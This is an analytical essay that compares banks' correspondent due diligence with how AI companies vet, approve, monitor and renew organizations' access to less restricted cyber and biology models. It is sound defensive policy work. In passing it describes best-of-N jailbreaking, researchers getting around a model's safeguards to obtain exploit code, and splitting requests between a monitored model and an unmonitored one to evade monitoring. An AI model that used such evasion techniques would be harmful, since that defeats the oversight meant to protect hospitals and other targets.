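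Banks have also reduced paperwork by agreeing on a common questionnaire for correspondent relationships, published by the Wolfsberg Group. AI companies could agree on a similar one for security controls, so that a small firm could prepare one set of answers for both Anthropic and OpenAI. A dishonest firm could prepare false answers, which is another reason to ask for records.

### When the applicant has customers of its own

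So far the users have all been the applicant's own staff. Correspondent banks face a harder case with what FATF calls payable-through accounts, which the respondent lets its customers use directly, for example by writing cheques. The Wolfsberg Group considers such an account riskier if the correspondent has no information about the people using it, since they no longer go through the respondent.

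FATF allows these accounts under stricter conditions. The correspondent must be able to identify the ultimate user. It must also be satisfied that the respondent properly checked the customers who have direct access, monitors their transactions, and will provide information on any of them on request. The correspondent still doesn't have to vet its customer's customers itself, but it needs much better reasons to trust the respondent's vetting.

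Similarly, approval for Anthropic's cyber program covers only an organization's internal use, meaning work on its own systems or bug-hunting that it does independently. To use the additional access for customers, an organization needs separate approval for each service or product, and a company officer has to sign off. Serving customers without this approval is grounds for removal from the program.

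| Arrangement | What the outside customer gets | Closest banking arrangement | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Ordinary correspondent account | Accepts applications |
| Constrained product | A defensive tool, with no way to direct the model or see its raw output | Between the two | Accepts applications for Defense Access only, with data retention |
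| Unconstrained product | For example, the ability to prompt the model | Payable-through account | Not yet available |

OpenAI is stricter about biology. It approves GPT-Rosalind for internal work by authorized staff and doesn't let customers build it into products for outsiders.

FATF permits payable-through accounts, but Anthropic is stricter about direct use and doesn't yet permit the equivalent. This is justified because, in practice, a correspondent bank asks about an odd payment after it has gone through, which would be too late if an outsider had prompted a model for an exploit.

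The managed service also has a gap. Suppose a man hires an approved testing firm to break into a hospital's network and says he works there. The firm's staff operate Claude and review the report, so the arrangement meets Anthropic's description, but the man still receives a report showing how to get in. Preventing this depends on the firm checking that the hospital agreed to the test. Anthropic tells firms seeking this approval to be ready to explain how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, but the list doesn't include how they vet their clients. A correspondent bank would ask about this. Anthropic could too, by requiring the firm to describe how it confirms that a client has authority over a system and to produce the authorization for a few recent jobs.

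Banks also have to watch for customers they haven't been told about. A respondent may let other banks send payments through its account, which is called nesting, and FATF expects the correspondent to be able to detect undisclosed nesting. An organization with elevated AI access could similarly resell it. If a firm approved only for internal use keeps asking about the systems of 30 unrelated companies, it may be doing permitted bug-hunting, or it may have customers it hasn't told Anthropic about.

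## Who should approve elevated AI access

After staff have collected an applicant's records, references and ownership details, someone has to decide whether they are good enough. The law requires a senior manager to make this decision for some bank customers, but no such rule covers elevated AI access. A senior employee of the AI company, a responsible officer at the applicant, or a government official could decide, or they could share the decision. The company knows what its model can do and sees every application. The officer knows the staff who will use the model. The government may know something about the applicant that neither of them could find out, such as that a foreign intelligence service funds it.

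### What the AI companies disclose

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses the rank of the person who decides on an application. Anthropic tells applicants to its Cyber Verification Program that it will email them a decision, but its guide doesn't name the job title, team or committee that decides for any of the three tiers. In its safety report on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI lists what it reviews before granting access, including the applicant's mission, governance and proposed use, but doesn't say who does the review.

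The same report mentions one internal approval, by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The group approved the safeguards plan for the release after finding that the plan sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Under that plan, OpenAI would vet customers, and whether a particular laboratory in Lyon passes that vetting is a separate decision. Similarly, a bank's board might approve the rules for private banking without seeing any client's file.

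Older documents also don't identify who approves access. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company exempted some organizations from filters against biological weapons. The company required an established relationship, a legitimate organization, basic security and a history of following its usage policy, but the document doesn't identify who judged whether an organization met these requirements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of that time created a senior role, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy, but the officer's published duties concerned the policy as a whole. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says only that "we" consider a range of governance and safety indicators.

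An outsider can't tell whether a two-day decision at either company comes from an experienced security engineer, a contractor with a checklist or software, though senior people may well decide the hardest cases. Publishing the decision-maker's job title for each tier would be enough, since publishing names would invite pressure from applicants.

### The responsible officer at the applicant

An officer of the applicant organization can take responsibility for the request but can't grant access. The person who signs OpenAI's form for biology research declares that they have authority to do so and have obtained every internal approval the organization requires. They also confirm that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge "after due inquiry and reasonable diligence". An administrator who signs without asking anyone in the laboratory has therefore made a false declaration, even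 if every answer is correct.

OpenAI holds the organization to a stricter standard than the signatory. The organization guarantees that its answers are "true and correct in all respects", so even an honest mistake could count as a breach, while the signatory declares only what they believe after checking. The consequences in the terms, such as losing access, also apply to the organization. The signatory probably risks dismissal, or prosecution if they lied.

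OpenAI also requires a lead for insider threats, who can know much more than the signatory, such as which scientist is leaving on bad terms and whose account was active at three in the morning. The lead can't know what a colleague intends, though. A vice-president who signs the form may never have visited the laboratory, but can shut the project down. The two roles work best when different people hold them. In a start-up, one founder might sign the form, lead on insider threats and be the model's main user, with nobody else to check how the model is used.

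In Anthropic's program, an owner or administrator of the organization's account must submit the application. This proves that the applicant controls the account, but at a large company the administrator may be a junior IT employee. When a firm wants to use its additional access to serve customers, Anthropic asks for more senior approval, and the firm must give the name and title of the company officer who signs off, along with a security contact. An officer can know what the firm sells and to whom, and has the power to stop selling it. Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide what the officer vouches for, so it is unclear what they would be responsible for if a client misused the firm's work.

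Like other attestations, these signatures mainly protect against carelessness at honest organizations, since a front company's officers will sign whatever the form requires.

### How the US government came to choose Mythos users

In June 2026, with almost no warning, the US government became an approver of access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Until then, Anthropic had chosen who could use them. By early June, about 200 organizations had access through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

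On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend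 access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code.

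The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that his department had never used. According to the Miami Herald, export control experts pointed out that customers use these models remotely, and the export regulations don't cover remote access.

Some early users kept access to an older version, Mythos Preview, which the US order did not name. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, names two of them, Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Constantin attributes the difference to the export rule rather than merit, so an organization could not have kept its access by handling the model carefully.

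On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". An annex to his letter listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees could use the model too. Organizations not on the list still needed a licence. In Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, John Coleman, a lawyer at a free speech organization, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked these companies or why it had left out everyone else.

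The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 went back only to US organizations that the government had approved (Newsday, 2026), while Anthropic kept negotiating over access for its other partners at home and abroad. So the government still influenced who got Mythos 5 after the formal restrictions ended. In late August, Anthropic was still describing the expansion of Glasswing as a collaboration with the US government.

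OpenAI went through something similar without an export order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-approved partners. According to The Information, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Executives said OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback on it, but that they couldn't share how the White House approved customers, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

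When OpenAI announced the public launch in July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and said the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. That left nobody clearly responsible for refusing customers during the preview, because OpenAI and the government could each say the other had decided.

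### What a government adds

The best reason to involve governments in approving access is that they hold secret intelligence. Semafor reports that US officials worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic might have found nothing alarming in that company's public records. Governments also earn no fees from the applicants they approve.

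But governments have interests of their own. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the June order as punishment. The timing doesn't prove this, and the Amazon report gives another explanation, but the government couldn't easily rebut the suspicion because it had published no criteria.

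Official caution can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction can slow the repair of software flaws and push people towards less transparent workarounds. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

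The joint review for Specialized Access, the top tier of Anthropic's cyber program, is a more sensible use of government, because officials probably know more than an AI company about the power grids and other systems these applicants want to test. But Anthropic doesn't disclose which agency takes part, whether that agency can veto an applicant, or who would explain a refusal.

The published conditions don't limit this tier to American organizations either. A French grid operator would apparently have to let US officials help review its application, which must describe the testing it can't do with Red Team Access, and it might reasonably refuse to do so. Even where the government must keep its reasons secret, Anthropic could tell a rejected applicant whether the objection came from the government or from Anthropic's staff.

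### Which applications need a senior decision

In banks, senior approval does little unless the approver has time to read the file and sometimes refuses. Suppose an AI company receives 2,000 applications a month for its most basic tier and 20 for its highest, and a senior executive can spend 20 hours a month on approvals. The executive could spend an hour on each application for the highest tier, or 36 seconds on each application for the basic tier, which is only long enough to check that the form has been filled in.

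Most applications for a basic tier depend on whether an identity document or company registration is genuine. A trained reviewer can judge that at least as well as an executive, and faster. Waiting for an executive's approval would also make it harder for Anthropic to meet its two-day target for Defense Access.

Reviewers for the middle tier need expertise more than rank. Someone who has worked as a hospital network tester will learn more from a redacted test report than a vice-president will. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already running late, and requiring a senior signature would add to the delay. Reviewers could instead send senior staff the few applications where the evidence conflicts or the applicant wants an exception to the rules.

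Senior approval makes most sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and the company couldn't undo it. Examples include a laboratory that wants a biology model without real-time filters and a team that wants to attack a copy of an interbank payment system. These grants are few enough that a senior person can read the evidence and call the applicant. As at a bank, the record should include any staff objections and any conditions on the approval.

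A senior person can also keep track of how many people have access in total, which someone handling one application at a time will miss. If a company approves 30 organizations for a tier that allows 25 users each, up to 750 people could use its least restricted model. Each approval may be reasonable on its own, but someone should decide whether 750 is too many.

### Should the approver be independent of sales?

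An AI company, like a bank, earns money from the customers it approves. The direct income from one grant of access may be modest. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) a customer sends to Claude Mythos 5.2 and $40 per million the customer receives. If each member of a 75-person red team sent 50 million tokens a month and received 5 million, the team would pay $45,000 a month, or $540,000 a year.

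The wider relationship can matter much more. If the same customer spends $20 million a year on ordinary models and hints that it will move to a competitor, the salesperson on the account has a strong reason to want the red team approved. Both companies also plan to go public, which gives their managers a reason to show growing revenue.

Sales staff have had at least a small part in the process. Under the earlier version of Anthropic's cyber program, customers whose accounts had a sales manager were to contact their sales representative "to get started", according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that sales staff approved applications, but it hasn't published a rule barring them from doing so either.

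An approver whose pay doesn't depend on sales can refuse a valuable customer without losing a bonus. This also helps small applicants, such as a two-person testing firm, that have no account manager to argue for them. If an approved customer later attacks a hospital, the company can show that nobody who stood to earn a commission made the decision.

There are good arguments for involving sales. A salesperson may have visited the customer's office and met its red team, which is better evidence than a website. An independent reviewer who never speaks to sales loses that knowledge, but one who relies on sales for all the facts is not really independent. Deutsche Bank's committee had this problem when it accepted the business side's account of Jeffrey Epstein.

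Independent reviewers can also become too cautious. They will be blamed if a customer they approved causes harm, but probably not if a hospital they rejected fails to find a flaw. Nobody inside the company is completely independent, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares. However, a single customer will rarely affect the share price.

On balance, the company should keep sales staff out of the decision but use what they know. A salesperson can write down whom they met and what they saw, and the reviewer can check the important parts. Sales staff can appeal a refusal in writing to a senior person whose pay doesn't depend on that customer. The company should also check for excessive caution by counting how many rejected applicants it approves on a second attempt with essentially the same evidence.

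## Stated purpose, monitoring and renewal of AI access

After an AI company approves an organization, it still has to decide what the approval covers and how long it lasts. A bank uses a customer's stated purpose mainly to predict what the customer will do, and a payment that doesn't fit is usually just a reason to ask questions. An AI company controls what its product does for each user, so it can unlock only the work the applicant described, and only for the people who will do it.

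### Turning a purpose into a permission

OpenAI's biology terms limit use of the program to "Approved Use Cases", meaning legitimate research that the institution has authorized and the customer described in its application. Vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching can qualify. A laboratory that got access to design vaccines would break its contract by starting a project it hadn't described in its application, even a harmless one.

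The cybersecurity terms also tie the purpose to particular logins. They appear in English in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay version of the application form. OpenAI approves the organization's ID, its API keys (passwords that software uses to reach the model) and specific user IDs. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and it is responsible for everything anyone does with those credentials.

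A software setting can stop the wrong person from using a model, while a contract lets OpenAI punish the customer afterwards. In Anthropic's developer console, an approval has no effect until the customer's administrator assigns it. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, it then applies only in the chosen workspaces, which are separate areas of the customer's account with their own members. On Enterprise plans, the administrator assigns it to a role instead. On the smaller plans, which qualify only for Defense Access, it turns on automatically, and on a Team plan every user gets it. Anthropic advises customers to give Red Team Access to their testers, Defense Access to other people who do security work, and neither to everyone else. The approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a tester who asks about viruses that infect people gets the same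 refusals as any other user.

OpenAI's Daybreak works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the customer should receive confirmation of which users, workspace, models and products OpenAI has approved. The additional access is off until an account owner turns it on for particular people or projects, and some users must also switch it on themselves before making a request. OpenAI also sets different limits for each model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, and a customer needs Daybreak Red for that.

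| Part of the stated purpose | What the AI company can enforce | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of work | Which tier and models the customer gets | Whether an allowed technique serves an honest end |
| Who will do it | Named users, roles and workspaces | What each user intends |
| Where they will work | For GPT-6 Cyber, a list of permitted internet addresses | Who else is in the building |
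| Which systems they will test | Very little | Whether each system's owner agreed |

The last row is the weak one because software can't tell a hospital that consented to a test from one that didn't, even though it can separate writing exploits from analysing malware. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That should help keep an honest tester's AI agent from straying from the agreed network into a neighbouring one, but it helps much less when the user lies about the scope.

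### What the AI company can see

A bank sees amounts, dates and names, and has to infer the purpose of a payment from them. The €175,000 that the lorry exporter received from Dubai looks the same whether it paid for seven lorries or nothing. An AI company may have the user's request, the attached files and the model's reply. With these records, it can see directly if a laboratory that applied to study crop diseases starts asking how a virus infects human lungs.

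For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its biology model, OpenAI lists four kinds of signal that it uses to assess possible misuse:

- automated classifiers that look for dangerous content;
- indicators about the whole account or organization;
- information from the customer;
- specialist review of potentially high-risk activity, where available.

OpenAI looks for weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorized access and use that is "materially inconsistent" with the approved purpose. It also tries to watch for customers that let their security controls lapse or change who uses the model. When a request could be honest or dangerous, reviewers consider its apparent purpose as well as its risk. The stated purpose therefore also helps honest customers, because a question about making a virus more stable is less alarming from a laboratory that said it would develop vaccines.

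Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 works is about 95%. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record would block nearly all of them without linking them, while a system that keeps records could suspend the account after the first 20.

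### The 30-day rule and its exceptions

Anthropic therefore keeps requests to its most capable models, and the models' replies, for 30 days. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform that offers these models, including other companies' clouds. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider keeps neither requests nor replies.

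By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited circumstances, for example when an automated system has flagged possible harm. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Everyone in the Cyber Verification Program must accept data retention unless their organization already has an exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models. Those organizations may use the program for internal work with zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company is offering eligible customers a temporary exemption for Fable models, but its real-time filters and usage policy still apply to them. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it.

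Only organizations with this exemption can currently use the program on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated flags that the program requires by default. Anthropic therefore can't examine the past requests of any customer using the program there. That may be reasonable if these customers are well-known banks with good controls of their own, but it makes the original vetting matter more.

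The temporary exemption is meant to last until customers can move to a new system. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which customers can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems look for serious misuse over a rolling period and send warnings directly to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

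The design suits a large bank worried about a rogue employee or a stolen password, because the bank's security team wants to catch both. It is a poor defence against a front company, whose owners would receive the warnings about their own misuse. If a customer has access to offensive tools, Anthropic should therefore also receive at least a minimal alert.

OpenAI's equivalent does seem to send such an alert to the AI company. Its existing checks for customers with zero data retention look at each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing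 the requests or replies. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally have to set up this system. OpenAI could learn from such a signal that something is wrong, but its staff would need the customer's help to find out what.

### What monitoring misses

Customers have good reasons to keep their requests private. A drug company may be asking about a molecule it hasn't patented, and a bank may be discussing a merger. Anthropic found that many regulated customers have rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own. A testing firm's requests are sensitive because they describe flaws that its clients haven't repaired yet. A store of such requests from hundreds of firms would be a valuable target for a thief.

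Even a reviewer who can read everything may not be able to tell whether a request is legitimate. The hospital's security team and the extortion gang from the earlier example could both describe the same request as an authorized test. OpenAI's filters have the same difficulty, and the company says they may still block requests from approved Daybreak customers that seem too ambiguous to complete safely.

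The harmful step also happens outside the AI company's systems. A bank carries out the payment it is worried about, but an AI company only supplies text or code. A user can run an exploit on another computer, and a scientist works with real viruses in a laboratory. Users can also divide the work among several models. In June 2026, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders told the US government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A careful attacker could therefore ask Claude the innocent-looking questions and take the revealing ones to an unmonitored model.

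The 30-day limit also means that if a victim discovers an attack after three months, Anthropic will have deleted the requests unless something flagged them at the time.

### Controls that work faster than an annual review

A yearly review suits facts that change slowly, such as who owns a company or whether it is still accredited. AI misuse can happen much faster. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June 2026 that Mythos had broken into almost all of the US government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours" during testing. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment to the Associated Press. Even if he exaggerated, a yearly review would not stop an attack that takes hours.

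The models change quickly too. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 at the end of August and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Someone who judged in September that a firm could safely use Mythos 5.1 was not judging whether it could safely use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic nevertheless includes both in every tier and doesn't mention a new application for Mythos 5.2 in its guide. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which is more cautious but means more paperwork for customers.

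Both companies have controls that act between reviews:

| Control | How quickly it acts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of users | Access stops while the customer is over the limit | Anthropic's two higher tiers, in its developer console |
| Expiring API keys | Within seven days | Anthropic's Defense Access, until 15 December 2026 |
| Customer switches access off | About 10 to 15 minutes | OpenAI's Daybreak |
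| Duty to report misuse | Within 24 hours for biology, "immediately" for cybersecurity | OpenAI's terms |
| Duty to report changed facts | Immediately, in writing | OpenAI's terms |
| Withdrawal by the AI company | At any time | Both companies |

Replacing API keys every seven days still leaves a thief plenty of time. A key stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average, which is more than enough for an attack that takes hours. A credential that expires after an hour would leave the thief about 30 minutes. This is a good reason for Anthropic to stop accepting API keys for Defense Access, as it already has for the higher tiers in its console. OpenAI's list of permitted internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber also helps, because a stolen key won't work from the thief's own network.

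The 24-hour notice has a similar weakness, since the 24 hours start only when the customer suspects something. If someone steals a login at six on Friday evening and the customer first suspects it at nine on Monday morning, the customer can report it at nine on Tuesday morning, 87 hours after the theft, and still meet the deadline. The duty is most useful for limiting further misuse and for warning the AI company that other customers may be at risk.

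An AI company can withdraw access quickly when it wants to. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day of the US government's June order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026), though that cut off every customer. Normally a company needs to suspend only one user or workspace, so that a hospital doesn't lose its defensive tools because one account looks suspicious.

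### The Mythos leak of April 2026

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, citing documents and one unnamed person, that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

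*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The group reportedly combined the contractor's access with leaked information about the company's practices to guess where the model was. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Better vetting of customers would not have prevented this, because the access reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. But the case does show that approving an organization can give access to a large number of people. Anthropic had chosen about 40 companies. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at those companies had access, and he thought a leak was bound to happen.

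Arithmetic supports him. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it during a year, through malice or carelessness. If 40 companies each give access to 50 people, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. If each company gives access to 10 people, it falls to about 33%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but having fewer users would reduce the risk whatever the true figure is.

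Anthropic's current rules partly reflect this. In its two higher tiers, a customer may add only people on the team named in its application, and each must meet the tier's security requirements. But the administrator can add them without a new application, so Anthropic still relies on the customer to judge each person. It would be slow for Anthropic to vet every user itself, and doing so would probably have cleared most contractors anyway. Individual logins at least let Anthropic see which account made a request and shut that account down without affecting the others.

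### No fixed renewal date

Neither Anthropic's guide to the Cyber Verification Program nor OpenAI's published terms for cybersecurity and biology sets a fixed date by which access must be reviewed or renewed. Anthropic may review access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and OpenAI may ask for more documents before letting a customer continue.

Individual Daybreak users are tested more continuously. They need a paid plan, stricter account security and a physical security key, and existing users had until 1 October 2026 to comply. If they later turn the security off, OpenAI can remove their access, and they have to verify their identity again to get it back. The test covers account security, but not whether users still do the work they described.

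An expiry date would catch cases that no event prompts anyone to review. A firm might finish the project it applied for and forget about its access, while 20 people can still log in. Nobody would check, because no one has broken a rule or triggered a filter. If the approval ended after six months unless the firm renewed it, the unused access would end without anyone having to notice it.

To renew, a customer could confirm its owners, purpose and list of users, explain any changes, and send its latest access review, without repeating the full application. If an AI company had 200 customers in its higher tiers and spent an hour on each renewal twice a year, it would need 400 hours, about a quarter of one reviewer's working year. Requiring renewal would still be harmful if it cut off a hospital during an attack. The company could avoid this by keeping defensive access in place while it considers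 the renewal, much as Anthropic already gives applicants a lower tier while they wait for a higher one.

### An invented example: a 40-person testing firm

In an invented example, a penetration-testing firm in Antwerp has 40 employees, 18 of whom are testers. It wants a model that will write exploits, and it gives this purpose:

"Our 18 testers examine the web applications and office networks of hospitals and insurers in Belgium and the Netherlands, with the owner's written permission. We will use the model to confirm that flaws are real and to write code that demonstrates them. We expect about six jobs a month. We do not test power systems, payment networks or medical devices in use."

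"Cybersecurity research" would also have been true, but it would have given the AI company nothing to compare with later requests.

At Anthropic, the firm would apply for Red Team Access and would also need the separate approval for serving clients, probably as a managed service. OpenAI doesn't allow client services under ordinary Daybreak access and directs such firms to a separate partner program. A firm that overlooked this could break the rules by doing the work described in its purpose statement.

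The firm holds a recognised testing accreditation in its own name, which is the main evidence Anthropic asks for. A more careful reviewer would also ask who owns the firm and check the clients' written permission for two recent jobs.

The firm names its 18 testers and two administrators, who count towards the limit in Anthropic's console. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, which is more than the firm's 40 people. The AI company should therefore set the limit at 20, so that the sales staff and the receptionist can't get access by mistake.

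The purpose statement then tells the company what to look for:

| What the firm said | What would fit | What should prompt a question |
|---|---|---|
| About six jobs a month | Work on a few networks, for a week or two each | Thirty networks in one weekend |
| Hospitals and insurers | Patient-record software, claims websites | The controls of a power station |
| 18 testers in two countries | Mostly working hours, with some late nights | One account active in two countries at once |
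| Confirming flaws | Requests that start from something a tester found | Hundreds of near-identical requests after a refusal |

None of these proves misuse. A tester may be on holiday with a laptop, or a hospital group may own 30 networks. The company should ask the firm's security contact to show that the client gave permission, and could suspend the one account while it waits.

The firm might ask for zero data retention because its requests describe flaws its clients haven't fixed. The AI company should probably refuse, because the firm is small, wants offensive tools, and has no large security department that could investigate warnings independently of the testers. If clients object to retention, the firm can use a standard model with fewer abilities for their work.

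Under an approval designed along these lines, the firm's first year might look like this:

| Month | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A tester resigns | The administrator removes her account that day; the file stays closed |
| 3 | A power company offers the firm a contract | The firm asks for a wider purpose and waits for approval before using the model on that job |
| 4 | The AI company releases a much stronger model | A reviewer decides whether the approval should cover it |
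| 5 | A thief steals a laptop that is still logged in | The firm reports it within 24 hours; the AI company ends the session and checks the requests made since the theft |
| 6 | The approval is due to expire | The firm confirms its details and renews |
| 8 | A larger company buys the firm | The AI company examines the new owner before access continues |

Suppose a hospital complains in month 11 that one of the testers attacked its network without permission in month 9. The AI company has already deleted the requests because they didn't look unusual at the time. The approval should therefore have required the firm to record which client each session was for and keep those records for at least a year.
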